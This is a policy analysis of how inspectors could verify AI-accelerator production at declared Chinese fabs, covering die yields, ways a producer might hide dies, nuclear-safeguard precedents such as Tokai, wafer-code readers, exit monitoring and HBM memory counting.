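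None of these yields is for the smaller die in the Ascend 950. If its defect density matched the 910B's, a 20% yield for the older die would imply 38% for the new one, and 40% would imply 58%. But the 950 uses the newer N+3 process, so its true yield could be much lower. An inspector relying on published figures would have no grounds to reject a declared yield of 28%.

### Other losses that a producer could misstate

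CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources may have counted partly working dies as good, which would explain the newspaper's figure. CSIS's source said that about 16 of the roughly 80 Ascend 910B dies on a wafer worked at full performance. An unknown number worked less well, and the rest did not work. If about 16 dies worked less well, one source could truthfully report a yield of 20% and another 40%, depending on whether they counted those dies.

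An AI die contains many copies of the same computing block, so a partly damaged die can still work if the designer switches off the damaged blocks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says that most 910Bs and 910Cs ship with some blocks disabled. CSIS says that Huawei's customers have little interest in degraded chips. Both could be right if Huawei's standard specification allows for a few dead blocks and customers avoid anything worse. But a government assembling a secret cluster might accept the chips that customers refuse. A registry would therefore have to count any die that can still compute as a good one, whatever its grade. Otherwise, a producer could leave out thousands of usable dies without lying about its yield.

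Fabs also process wafers that they don't intend to sell. They use some only to check the machines, but on others they run real designs through an experimental version of the process. If the producer in the example made Ascend dies on 300 of its 10,000 monthly wafers and recorded those 300 as engineering wafers, it would gain about 15,000 good dies.

A producer could also hide chips by falsely reporting that whole batches failed. Wafers usually travel through a fab in lots of 25, and a malfunctioning machine can ruin an entire lot. At the example's true yield, a lot contains about 1,250 good dies. To hide 100,000 dies this way, the producer would have to write off 80 of its 400 lots every month, which any inspector would question. One or two false write-offs would be less conspicuous, but the inspector could still ask to see the ruined wafers.

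Yields normally improve as engineers gain experience, so the correct figure changes monthly. The Financial Times and Morgan Stanley figures both imply a gain of about 20 percentage points a year. At that pace, a producer that always declared its yield from six months earlier would understate the current yield by about ten points, and the declared figures would still follow a natural-looking curve. Patel and colleagues think that SMIC could well beat their forecast, and that even a small extra gain would let it make several million Ascend dies from fewer wafers than they had assumed. Slow declared progress would also be plausible, since CSIS reports that a shortage of inspection and measuring equipment has held back SMIC's yields. Because the Ascend is upgraded annually, engineers have to relearn part of the job each year, and inspectors have to re-estimate what yield to expect.

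Packaging losses can also hide chips. Suppose the fab in the example sends its 400,000 declared dies to a packaging plant, which assembles them into 200,000 accelerators. If 80% of the accelerators work but the plant declares 75%, it can hide 10,000 a month. That is a fifth of the number hidden by the false die yield, but these accelerators are complete, including their memory. Huawei plans to stack logic dies vertically in its Ascend accelerators from 2030, which would add another stage with its own losses. Epoch AI calculates that if each die had a 70% yield, about half of all two-die stacks would work, before counting bonding failures.

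### Missing plutonium at Tokai

Nuclear inspectors have long experience of plants whose books don't quite balance. In a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, as liquid or powder, they draw up a material balance. The amount left over is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded losses − closing stock

This figure is rarely zero, because every quantity in the sum has a measurement error. It can be negative if the plant finds more than it expected. Small entries are routine. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, lists 1.0 kg of plutonium as unaccounted for in one set of accounts, next to 1.6 kg lost through radioactive decay.

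CNIC calls material balances the core of IAEA safeguards. Lyman (2005) similarly argued in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* that the IAEA still had to be able to show that nobody was diverting material from declared plants, even though crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had turned attention to secret ones.

A much larger discrepancy built up at Tokai, a Japanese plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the plant had processed 1,003 tons of fuel since 1977 and extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium. In January 2003, the government disclosed that the plant should have extracted another 206 kg, more than 25 times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

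The 206 kg was technically a "shipper/receiver difference". Reactor operators had calculated how much plutonium their spent fuel contained, and the plant had measured less when it dissolved the fuel. In April, the Japanese science ministry explained most of the gap in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003):

- 106 kg had gone into tanks of liquid waste with sludge washed from the filters, bypassing the tank where the plant measured incoming plutonium.
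- 29 kg had decayed between leaving the reactors and reaching that tank.
- 12 kg had stuck to pieces of the metal tubes that had held the fuel.

That left 59 kg, or about 0.9% of the plutonium processed. MEXT considered this reasonable given the errors in the measurements and calculations, and the IAEA confirmed the corrected figures. So even after a long investigation, the ordinary error accumulated over 25 years amounted to enough plutonium for about seven bombs.

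The IAEA had found part of the problem by taking its own samples. It agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the liquid waste at random, and by 1998 its results differed from the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency was still confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. The accounts were not corrected for another five years, which the ministry conceded was too long.

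In May 1994, Japanese officials admitted that about 70 kg of plutonium had collected as dust on Tokai's fuel production line, inside 17 of the sealed glove boxes in which workers handle it, according to WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A spokesman for the operator said that nobody had expected so much to stick there. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, a Dr Takagi said that this was probably not diversion, but that other countries might suspect diversion if the IAEA could not establish exactly where the plutonium was. An honest chipmaker with poor records could likewise be suspected of hiding chips.

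### Why dies are easier to account for

A fab can count its dies exactly, so it has no equivalent of Tokai's 0.9% error. Plutonium can dissolve, decay and settle as dust, but each die is a solid object with a fixed place on a numbered wafer, and the wafer test map records a result for it.

An exact count cannot by itself expose a false yield, though. In the worked example, the books list 1,430,000 dies, of which 400,400 are good and 1,029,600 are rejects. The total is correct, but 100,100 of the dies listed as rejects are good, and inspectors can discover this only by examining the rejects.

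Suppose the producer has to keep all its rejects. If it has already removed the good dies, the store will be 100,100 dies short, almost one reject in ten. If the good dies are still there, inspectors can find them by re-testing a sample. A random sample of 50 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one good die. Some dies that really failed the first test would pass a second, because a needle made poor contact the first time or the die was close to the limit, so inspectors would need a larger sample and an agreed allowance for such cases. Storage would be manageable, since a month's rejects would weigh about three quarters of a tonne even at the wafer's full thickness.

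A producer might try to fill the gap in the store of rejects with other dies. It would need at least 700 extra wafers a month and would have to keep them out of the fab's records. The fraud would then depend on a false wafer count, which is easier to check than a yield. Cheaper imitations might satisfy someone who only weighed the rejects, so inspectors would have to look at a sample under a microscope. Checking each die's identity is harder, because a number stored in its fuses can't be read if the die is too badly damaged. Rejects would therefore need a visible mark, or would have to be kept in the order in which they came off the wafer.

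Wafer test maps might help reveal working chips that were falsely reported as failures. Genuine failures often form clusters or rings, so false ones scattered evenly among them could stand out. But the plant produces the maps, and if it has years of genuine examples, it could make a convincing false one.

The designer also controls the test. It decides how fast a die must run and how much current it may draw, and slightly stricter limits will cause working dies to be recorded as failures. Those dies will fail again if they are retested against the same limits. The IAEA could measure the plutonium in Tokai's waste without relying on the operator's results, because any competent laboratory knows how to measure plutonium. But to find out whether an Ascend die works, a laboratory would probably need Huawei's test program, which Huawei has good commercial reasons not to share.

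Inspectors can largely avoid this difficulty by watching the rejects being destroyed. If they count the rejects, check a sample for imitations and then watch a machine crush them all, it no longer matters whether the producer tested the dies honestly, because any good dies it listed as bad are crushed too. Engineers would want to keep some rejects to find out why they failed, and inspectors could log those individually. The counting and checking have to come before the crushing, because nobody can count or re-test fragments. If the producer crushes its rejects before the inspectors arrive, its own test map is the only evidence that they were ever bad.

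## What safeguards could work inside a declared fab?

Destroying rejected dies under supervision stops a producer from hiding good dies among bad ones, but only on wafers that reach testing. A fab that leaves whole wafers out of its records doesn't need to misreport their yield. Inspectors would therefore need their own count of the wafers, made inside the plant or at its gates.

Baker lists ways to detect under-reported output and undeclared machines at a declared fab. Baker adapts most of them from nuclear arms control and offers them as evidence that such a system is possible, not as policy advice. The descriptions are only a line or two each and don't show how well the methods would perform in a working fab.

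| Countermeasure | Against under-reported output | Against undeclared machines |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors on machines or the power supply | Measure production | – |
| Checks on purchases | Look for undeclared materials | Look for undeclared materials and machines |
| Continuous monitoring of exits | Looks for chips going out | Looks for chips going out, and machines or parts coming in |
| Verification of the building's design | – | Looks for secret rooms |
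| Searches | – | Look for the machines themselves |

### Counting wafers at the machines

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Inspectors could hardly put sensors on all of them. Lithography machines are the obvious place to count wafers, because a fab has few of them and every wafer passes through them dozens of times.

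Suppose an advanced wafer needs 40 passes. A fab that declares 10,000 wafers a month should then record about 400,000 passes. If the counter shows 436,000, the extra 36,000 are enough for 900 unreported wafers, roughly the monthly number needed for the secret cluster described earlier. Some extra passes are legitimate, because the fab strips off a badly printed layer and exposes the wafer again. If these repeats add 2%, they explain only about 8,000 of the extra passes at this fab. Across 45,000 wafers a month, the capacity that SemiAnalysis attributed to SMIC, the same 2% would be 36,000 passes, so 900 unreported wafers could go unnoticed.

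A sensor that reads the code on each wafer avoids this problem because it counts a returning wafer only once. Fabs already collect such data. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, publishes standards that let machines from different makers report to the same factory software. SEMI T7 specifies a small square code on the back of a 300-millimetre wafer. SEMI E90 covers how a machine reports the wafers that enter and leave it, and SEMI E142 covers wafer test maps. The software uses these reports to build a history of each wafer. Packaging plants grind off the code when they thin the wafer, but by then each die can carry its own number in its fuses.

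Inspectors could pick a hundred wafers on the factory floor and ask for their histories, but the operator runs the software that records those histories and could set it to ignore certain batches. An independent reader that scans wafer codes at the lithography machine's loading port would give inspectors a list the operator can't edit. Any code on that list but missing from the fab's records would point to an unreported wafer.

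The operator might block the reader on a lithography machine and report a fault. Nuclear inspectors deal with this risk by sealing their cameras, authenticating the data and testing equipment against known samples. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors this way, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A fab agreement could also require a lithography machine to stop while its reader is out of order. That would be expensive, because an idle lithography machine soon holds up the rest of the line. Otherwise the readers would have little effect on production, but they would record how many passes each wafer needs, which is part of the fab's manufacturing recipe.

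A meter on the power supply would reveal less about the fab's operations, but it would also be worse at detecting undeclared production. Much of a fab's electricity goes to air filters, cooling and vacuum pumps that run whether or not wafers are moving, so a 2% rise in output would probably not show up in the readings.

### Checking what the fab buys

Blank wafers are the most useful purchase to check because each processed wafer started as one. Chemicals and gases give a rougher figure, since use per wafer varies with the product and the recipe. Even the wafer count is inexact, because fabs polish and reuse some test wafers. A producer could describe 900 wafers a month as test wafers, and inspectors would have to ask to see them.

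Purchases also produce documents outside the fab, which can contradict the operator's account. Baker cites Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. This method depends on a supplier the state doesn't control, and China has its own makers of 300-millimetre wafers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, recommend analysing customs data and name local manufacture as the way to evade it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes trade-data analysis as deployable today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of tracking materials and parts as "Medium" and estimates that it would take one to three years to set up. According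 to that survey, it is unclear whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

Machines are easier to track than materials, provided that inspectors track the right ones. The draft agreement suggests monitoring extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but SMIC has none. It relies on older immersion machines, which are cheaper, more widely available and less tightly restricted (American Enterprise Institute, *The Lithography Loophole*, 2026). A list of declared machines in China would have to start with these. Their foreign makers know the serial numbers and often service the machines for years. There would be no such outside record for Chinese-made machines.

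Checks on purchases hardly disturb production. They would, however, give inspectors a list of every company that still supplies the fab.

### Guarding the exits

Exit monitoring comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under that treaty and the later START I, the two countries monitored three former missile assembly plants on each other's territory. Up to 30 monitors lived beside a plant and never went inside. A fence with sensors or cameras surrounded the site. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few gates, with advance notice, and the monitors could look at, measure, weigh and, if necessary, X-ray it. The rules banned open underground passages, and the monitors had their own power supply.

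The missile monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but monitors at a fab would have to check almost everything that leaves, including waste, empty chemical drums and machine parts going out for repair. The 500,000 dies in a secret cluster of 250,000 Ascend 950s would weigh about 360 kilograms. Fabs normally ship whole wafers, which are harder to conceal, but at a 35% yield those dies would take up only 10,000 wafers. That is 400 boxes of 25, or about eight a week for a year. Opening a wafer box at the gate could let in dust that ruins the wafers, so monitors would need a scanner or their own clean room.

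They would also have to put the fence around all connected fabs. An automated overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's fabs, and SemiAnalysis considers them effectively one fab. A fence around only one of the buildings would leave the track as a large unguarded exit.

Baker notes that New START, the 2010 successor to START I, dropped exit monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. This is weaker evidence against using it at fabs than it seems, because the treaty had other ways to catch an extra missile. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines, and inspectors can count the missiles on their bases, but satellites can't count wafers inside a fab. Exit monitoring at a fab would catch unrecorded boxes and new machines arriving in crates, but not a box of accelerator wafers labeled as phone processors.

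### Looking for hidden rooms and machines

A lithography machine running around the clock at 150 passes an hour can print 2,700 wafers a month if each wafer needs 40 passes. One undeclared machine could therefore do the printing for three secret clusters a year. The operator could send the wafers back to declared machines for the other steps, without needing a complete hidden production line. Inspectors would therefore want a few code readers on another type of machine that every wafer has to go through.

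The IAEA requires states to submit the floor plans of nuclear plants, then checks them by eye, with simple measuring tools, and with satellite images. It sometimes uses equipment that can detect altered rooms or underground rooms nearby. Inspectors could do the same at a fab. They could also follow the pipes and ducts, since a secret room would need its own filtered air, purified water and gases. The IAEA makes these checks both during and after construction. China is still building fabs, so an early agreement would let inspectors see plants before the walls are closed up. Under a later agreement, they would have to rely more on the operator's drawings.

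In a search, inspectors would compare the machines on the floor with the declared list. Baker worries that data centre operators might move undeclared chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, and proposes posting guards at the doors during a search. A fab operator could hardly move a lithography machine this way, since it is about the size of a bus and takes weeks to install. Production could continue during the search, but foreign inspectors would walk past every machine in the building.

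Wasil and colleagues suggest an easier check, which is to calculate the most chips a fab could make from its floor area or number of lithography machines. This would expose an absurd declaration, but not an extra 2% of chips made on declared machines, unless the fab was already running at full capacity.

Baker considers both the sensors and the combined methods for detecting undeclared machines highly reliable, meaning at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempt. That seems plausible for the machines, because they are large, few and hard to move. It is too optimistic for output if the sensors only count wafers, since a fab can report the right number of wafers and misstate what is on them.

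### Telling an accelerator wafer from a phone wafer

SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC has made both Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and its Ascend 910B AI accelerator on 7 nm-class processes. A producer could print Ascend dies on 900 wafers a month, record them as phone wafers, and pass every check on purchases, machines and production totals.

AI chips may be harder to tell from phone chips as wafers than as finished accelerators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls the two "easily differentiated" because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. This seems to contradict its warning elsewhere that a chip's function is difficult to discern from the outside, but the "easily differentiated" passage is about finished accelerators, and a logic wafer has no memory stacks on it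 yet. The die may have a connection for them along its edge, but the Ascend 950PR appears to use memory closer to the kind found in phones. Matrix circuits are not unique to AI chips either, since Huawei's phone processors contain small versions of the Ascend's.

Arms inspectors have faced this problem before. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The missiles had different warheads. Inspectors have more differences to work with when they compare wafers.

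Inspectors could use die size to tell phone chips from AI accelerators. By the earlier dies-per-wafer formula, a wafer holds about 460 Kirin 9020 phone dies of 137 mm², but only 143 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. The difference is visible in the grid on a finished wafer, and the lithography machine must also be programmed with the size and spacing of the pattern. Huawei could get around the check by designing an accelerator from phone-sized dies. Six of them would have about the same area as the two dies in an Ascend 950, but packaging them and moving data between them would be harder.

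A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and each chip design needs its own set of dozens. Inspectors could register every set, log when a machine loads a mask, and keep the accelerator masks under seal between production runs. A code on the mask's container would not be enough, because the operator could put a different mask inside. A chipmaker with its own mask shop could also make an undeclared set. It might also put two designs on one mask, which has room for an Ascend 950 die and two phone dies. The second design would be visible on the wafers but not in the mask log.

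**Test equipment.** During wafer test, a probe card touches each die with needles that have to match the positions of its contacts, so a phone processor and an accelerator need different probe cards as well as different test programs. An inspector on the test floor could spot a probe card for an Ascend accelerator on a machine that was supposed to be testing phone wafers, without learning what the test program does. This check fails if the producer tests the accelerator wafers somewhere else.

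**Samples.** Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors examine some chips partway through production, mainly to check that they contain any required control mechanisms. The same access would let inspectors check that the chips are the declared product. Suppose a fab declares 20,000 phone wafers in a month, but 900 of them actually carry Ascend accelerators. If inspectors choose 70 at random from the reader's list, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one false wafer. They could learn what the real phone chip looks like without the fab's help by buying the phone and opening it. Under a microscope, most of an accelerator die is the same computing block repeated many times, while a phone processor has many different parts, so even a blurred image would often be enough to tell them apart.

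Sampling looks like the best of these methods because the inspectors choose the wafers and can judge them against a reference that the producer didn't supply. It requires much less than a full check of the circuit, since finding out whether a wafer carries phone processors is far easier than finding a hidden change of a few transistors. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder problem of an attacker who could tamper with a chip anywhere from design to manufacturing, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

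Chips that fall between the categories would be harder to classify. A processor for cars, robots or workstations may contain a lot of matrix circuitry and have a legitimate commercial use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections to check that a fab makes only authorised designs. Inspectors would then not have to classify each wafer on the spot, since any wafer that matched no approved design would be a violation. Negotiators would still have to argue about each design before approving it, but they would have time to measure a sample.

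Inspectors could check the fab's records against phone sales. At a 70% yield, 900 wafers a month recorded as phone wafers should produce about 3.5 million good phone processors a year. If the wafers carry Ascend chips instead, those processors don't exist. But Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, so the shortage might be within the error of market estimates. The company could also say that the processors were in storage, in which case inspectors could ask to see them.

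Chipmakers commonly record a die's production batch, wafer and position in its fuses. If inspectors obtained a hidden accelerator, they could use this information to trace it to one wafer and look up what the fab had called it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes tracing a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping papers and receiving records, because following every chip through all its resellers would not be feasible. But sampling registered accelerators would not reach those in a secret cluster, which inspectors could obtain only through a leak, a theft or a raid.

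### What an agreement would ask for

Article VI of the draft agreement would require monitoring of all facilities "producing or potentially producing" AI chips, so a fab could not keep inspectors out by claiming to make only phone processors. Monitoring would start at fabrication and cover high-bandwidth memory, logic, testing, packaging and assembly, as well as key inputs to production. It would follow each new accelerator until it was installed in a declared data centre. If a plant closed or changed its product, monitoring would end only after inspectors had overseen the closure or conversion. Production would have to stop wherever adequate monitoring was impossible.

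Another article would treat broken and defective AI chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Extending that rule to unpackaged dies would close the loophole that lets a fab hide working dies by reporting them as rejects. But the draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. That annex would have to cover the code readers, mask logs and wafer samples.

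*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls for similar tracking from fabrication to installation and argues that this is feasible because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of leading accelerators. That argument doesn't apply to a Chinese accelerator with logic from SMIC and memory from CXMT. Inspectors would need access to several Chinese companies, and TSMC's cooperation would not help.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs "High" for feasibility and estimates that they would take less than a year to set up. "High" means that the survey found no major technical obstacle. The ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the survey reports low confidence in most of them. They estimate how soon inspectors could start work, but not their chance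 of catching a producer that hides 2% of its wafers. Like the proposals of Wasil and colleagues, the ratings are based on reading and discussions with experts, not trials in a working fab.

Employees might notice undeclared production that monitoring equipment misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three use technology to oversee AI chips in data centres, so they can't detect an accelerator that never reaches a declared data centre. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. These could apply equally well to a fab and need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. A scheme to hide 900 wafers a month would probably need help from production planners, test engineers,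 packaging staff and drivers, though most of them would not have to know its purpose.

Wasil and colleagues think a determined government might stop employees from contacting inspectors, and they suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy. In China, an engineer who revealed undeclared production in such an interview would be accusing the government and would have no obvious way to leave the country afterwards. Interviews therefore seem more likely to expose inconsistent stories than to produce confessions.

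### The record at declared nuclear plants

The IAEA has inspected declared nuclear plants under comprehensive agreements since the early 1970s. In that time, Baker found, no state attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from one, although seven states pursued nuclear weapons while parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yugoslavia and South Korea reportedly diverted tiny amounts. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but gave up when American-led bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Baker searched a wide range of sources and found no such case, but this can't rule out a diversion that nobody discovered.

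Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA failed to notice while they were subject to the same agreements. These governments apparently preferred the trouble and expense of a secret plant to stealing material from one that inspectors visited. This is good evidence that routine inspection deters cheating at declared sites, even with measurement errors as large as those at Tokai.

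A state that wants a bomb can build a fairly small secret plant, but a hidden fab would probably be much harder to build and supply. If its declared fabs are the only realistic source of accelerators, a state might try harder to defeat the safeguards there than Iraq or Libya did at their declared nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors also had the backing of the great powers, and most of the states they inspected were much weaker than China, which would be the inspected state here.

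### The case for keeping inspectors out

China would have good reasons to refuse all this. The strongest is that the United States, the country most eager to inspect, is also trying to hold back Chinese chipmaking. According to IAPS, export controls on manufacturing equipment have significantly set back China's efforts to make AI chips. Access to SMIC's fabs would help Washington design better controls.

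Yields would show how well the present export controls are working. Combined with machine histories, they would also show which step ruins the most wafers, and thus which spare part or chemical SMIC would find hardest to do without. The recipes would show how its engineers print fine features without the best lithography machines, knowledge that took them years to acquire and that Chinese competitors would also like to have. A list of machines would show which foreign suppliers still sell to the fab, whether any equipment arrived through intermediaries, and which Chinese machines work well enough to replace foreign ones.

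The fear that inspections would expose sensitive information is realistic. SemiAnalysis used a track between two SMIC fabs, only one of which is on a US blacklist, to argue that the company was violating American sanctions. An inspector verifying floor plans would collect the same kind of evidence. The same fabs may also make chips for the Chinese military, and the layout of a plant's power and gas supplies would help a saboteur.

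*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state has to reveal information to prove compliance but believes that doing so makes it less secure. The paper considers this the central political challenge for some AI agreements. In the negotiations that led to the first US-Soviet arms limits in 1972, the Soviets rejected on-site inspection because they feared espionage.

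The choice of inspectors could make matters worse. Uppsala University (2026) found that in 95% of bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other. If an agreement between Washington and Beijing followed this pattern, Americans would inspect SMIC's fabs. Beijing might accept inspectors from an international body more easily, though it would still suspect that what they learned would reach Washington.

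Managed access, in which the host controls what inspectors see, could protect some of a fab's secrets. Under START I, the host escorted inspectors everywhere, controlled their travel, supplied some of their equipment and checked the rest. Wasil and colleagues likewise suggest giving inspectors only enough access to confirm compliance. At a fab, the host could turn off screens, cover labels and bring sampled wafers to a separate room. This would protect recipes fairly well, since they are mostly in software and can't be read from the outside of a machine. It would not hide where the machines came from, because inspectors searching for undeclared machines have to look at them, and an expert can recognise a lithography machine with its label covered. Perhaps the fab could deposit an encrypted inventory and unlock only the entries that inspectors picked at random. Even then, a few dozen visits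 would reveal much of the list.

Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. SMIC could move Ascend production into a building with no military work. That would make inspections there more acceptable, but inspectors would still need a way to confirm that nobody was making Ascends in the other buildings.

Sealed sensors would work better for the wafer count. A sealed reader could compare the codes it scans with the fab's declaration and report only mismatches, so inspectors would never see the production data. Both sides would have to trust the device, but China would worry that it was being used to spy, and the United States that someone had tampered with it. They could build it jointly, take apart one of several identical units chosen at random, and never let an installed unit leave the site. The yield is harder to keep secret because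 anyone who learns both the number of wafers and the number of good dies can calculate it. The sealed device would therefore have to do the material balance itself and give inspectors only the result.

Reciprocity would mean Chinese inspectors in American fabs, which would give Washington a reason to keep the rules on access modest. The exchange would be fair in form but unequal in practice, because the United States has more control over the machines that China needs than China has over those in American fabs. Beijing would still gain something, since it has restricted exports of several metals that chipmakers use and would learn where American plants depend on them. But much of the world's leading chip production is in Taiwan, so Washington could not open it to inspection by itself. The draft agreement suggests an arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants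 even though Taiwan is not a party to the treaty.

None of these replies fully answers the objection about export controls. The two governments could promise not to use inspection data for trade restrictions, but officials who had seen SMIC's supplier list would still know who the suppliers were. Relaxing the controls would be a more convincing offer, but Article VI as drafted doesn't do that. Any transfer of AI chip-making equipment would need the consensus of an executive council that included the United States, so Washington could still veto China's purchases of this equipment after China had opened its fabs.

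Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For fabs, the natural starting point would be exit monitoring, sealed code readers and a few wafer samples. Together, these would make it risky to secretly produce hundreds of wafers a month on declared machines. Inspectors could do most of this without walking the production line. Searching for undeclared machines is much more intrusive, and China might refuse it as long as the export controls last. Until China agreed, the possibility of a hidden lithography machine would remain the most serious gap.

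## Can counting memory reveal hidden accelerators?

An operator that hid a lithography machine from inspectors would still need memory for the accelerators it made, and in China HBM is much scarcer than logic dies. If inspectors could count the HBM stacks, they could calculate the largest number of accelerators that anyone could have made with them:

accelerators made ≤ usable HBM stacks / stacks per accelerator

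A million HBM stacks are enough for 125,000 accelerators like the Ascend 910C, which has eight 16 GB stacks, or 250,000 like the 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT, which has four 24 GB stacks. Packaging losses would reduce both numbers.

The secret cluster of 250,000 Ascend 950s would therefore need about a million stacks of HBM. Its logic dies would take up only about 2% of SMIC's advanced capacity, but the memory would take up most of the HBM that Huawei can get from Chinese makers in a year. By Epoch AI's estimate, that supply is about 1.2 million stacks for 2026.

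### Why the design matters

Suppose a packaging plant uses a million memory stacks and registers 125,000 accelerators. If each accelerator contains eight stacks, none are missing. If each contains four, the plant can't account for 500,000 stacks, enough for another 125,000 accelerators. Inspectors could X-ray or open a few registered accelerators to count the stacks inside.

They couldn't do this with a hidden accelerator, which might have a different design. A state short of memory could fit two stacks where Huawei fits four, and a million stacks would then be enough for 500,000 accelerators. Each would have half the memory, so a developer would have to spread a large model over more of them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could move towards designs with less memory, though it would then need more logic for each gigabyte. Nvidia may do the same. Early reports gave its planned Rubin Ultra 1 TB of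 memory, and later ones mention versions with as little as 192 GB. To be safe, inspectors would have to base their limit on the least memory a useful accelerator could have, which would make the limit looser.

The limit on accelerators also depends on the height of the memory stacks. The 950DT also comes in a 144 GB version, which probably has four stacks of twelve dies rather than four stacks of eight. Eight million good memory dies would make a million eight-die stacks or 667,000 twelve-die stacks. An inspector who counted only dies would therefore calculate a limit of 250,000 accelerators for the version with eight-die stacks and 167,000 for the version with twelve-die stacks.

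Published forecasts can mislead in the same way. Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs for 2026, which would use about 2 million stacks from CXMT. Epoch AI later estimated that domestic HBM would support almost as many accelerators, about 240,000, but these are 950DTs, which need only 1.2 million stacks, including those lost in packaging.

### Where Huawei's memory comes from

This table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 by source of memory. The last column accounts for the estimate's 80% packaging yield.

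| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Stacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory other than HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | None |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by stacks smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 4.3 million |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 1.2 million |
| 950DT | Smuggled stacks | 80,000 | 400,000 |

For the domestic HBM, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and everything from XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker. It models XMC's output as a tenth of CXMT's. It also assumes Huawei builds the 96 GB version of the 950DT, because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing the shorter stacks. If Huawei built the 144 GB version, the same memory dies would supply at most 160,000 accelerators.

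The figure for smuggled stacks is the least reliable. Epoch AI counted any monthly revenue above the normal level at two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part in smuggling as sales of restricted HBM. It converted the money into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte and assigned 80% to Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative" and presents it as a scenario rather than a point estimate.

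The assumed price alone could change the answer several times over. At $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent half as many stacks, enough for 40,000 accelerators instead of 80,000. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a broker in Shenzhen put the current price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a 24 GB stack, that is more than $160 per gigabyte. Distributors at the start of the chain presumably receive much less, but nobody outside the trade knows how much less.

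It is also unclear how much smuggling continues. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the two distributors had stopped, because their revenue had returned to normal, but didn't rule out other sources. In June 2026, Wang, Xie and Patel wrote in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that some Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM3, the generation before HBM3E.

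### From memory wafer to stack

HBM begins as ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, and goes through some extra steps. The fab prints memory dies on a wafer, etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper so that signals can pass between stacked dies. After a test, a grinder thins the wafer to about 50 micrometres, thinner than a sheet of paper, and a saw cuts it into separate dies. A bonding machine then stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die that handles the connections, and the maker tests the finished stack.

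Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass the wafer test and about 70% of eight-die stacks survive assembly, so only about 25% of the dies end up in a working stack. Taller stacks have more layers that can fail. If every layer has the same independent chance *q* of surviving, a stack of *n* layers survives with probability *q*ⁿ. A 70% yield for eight layers implies that *q* is about 95.6%, so the yield for twelve layers would be only about 59%.

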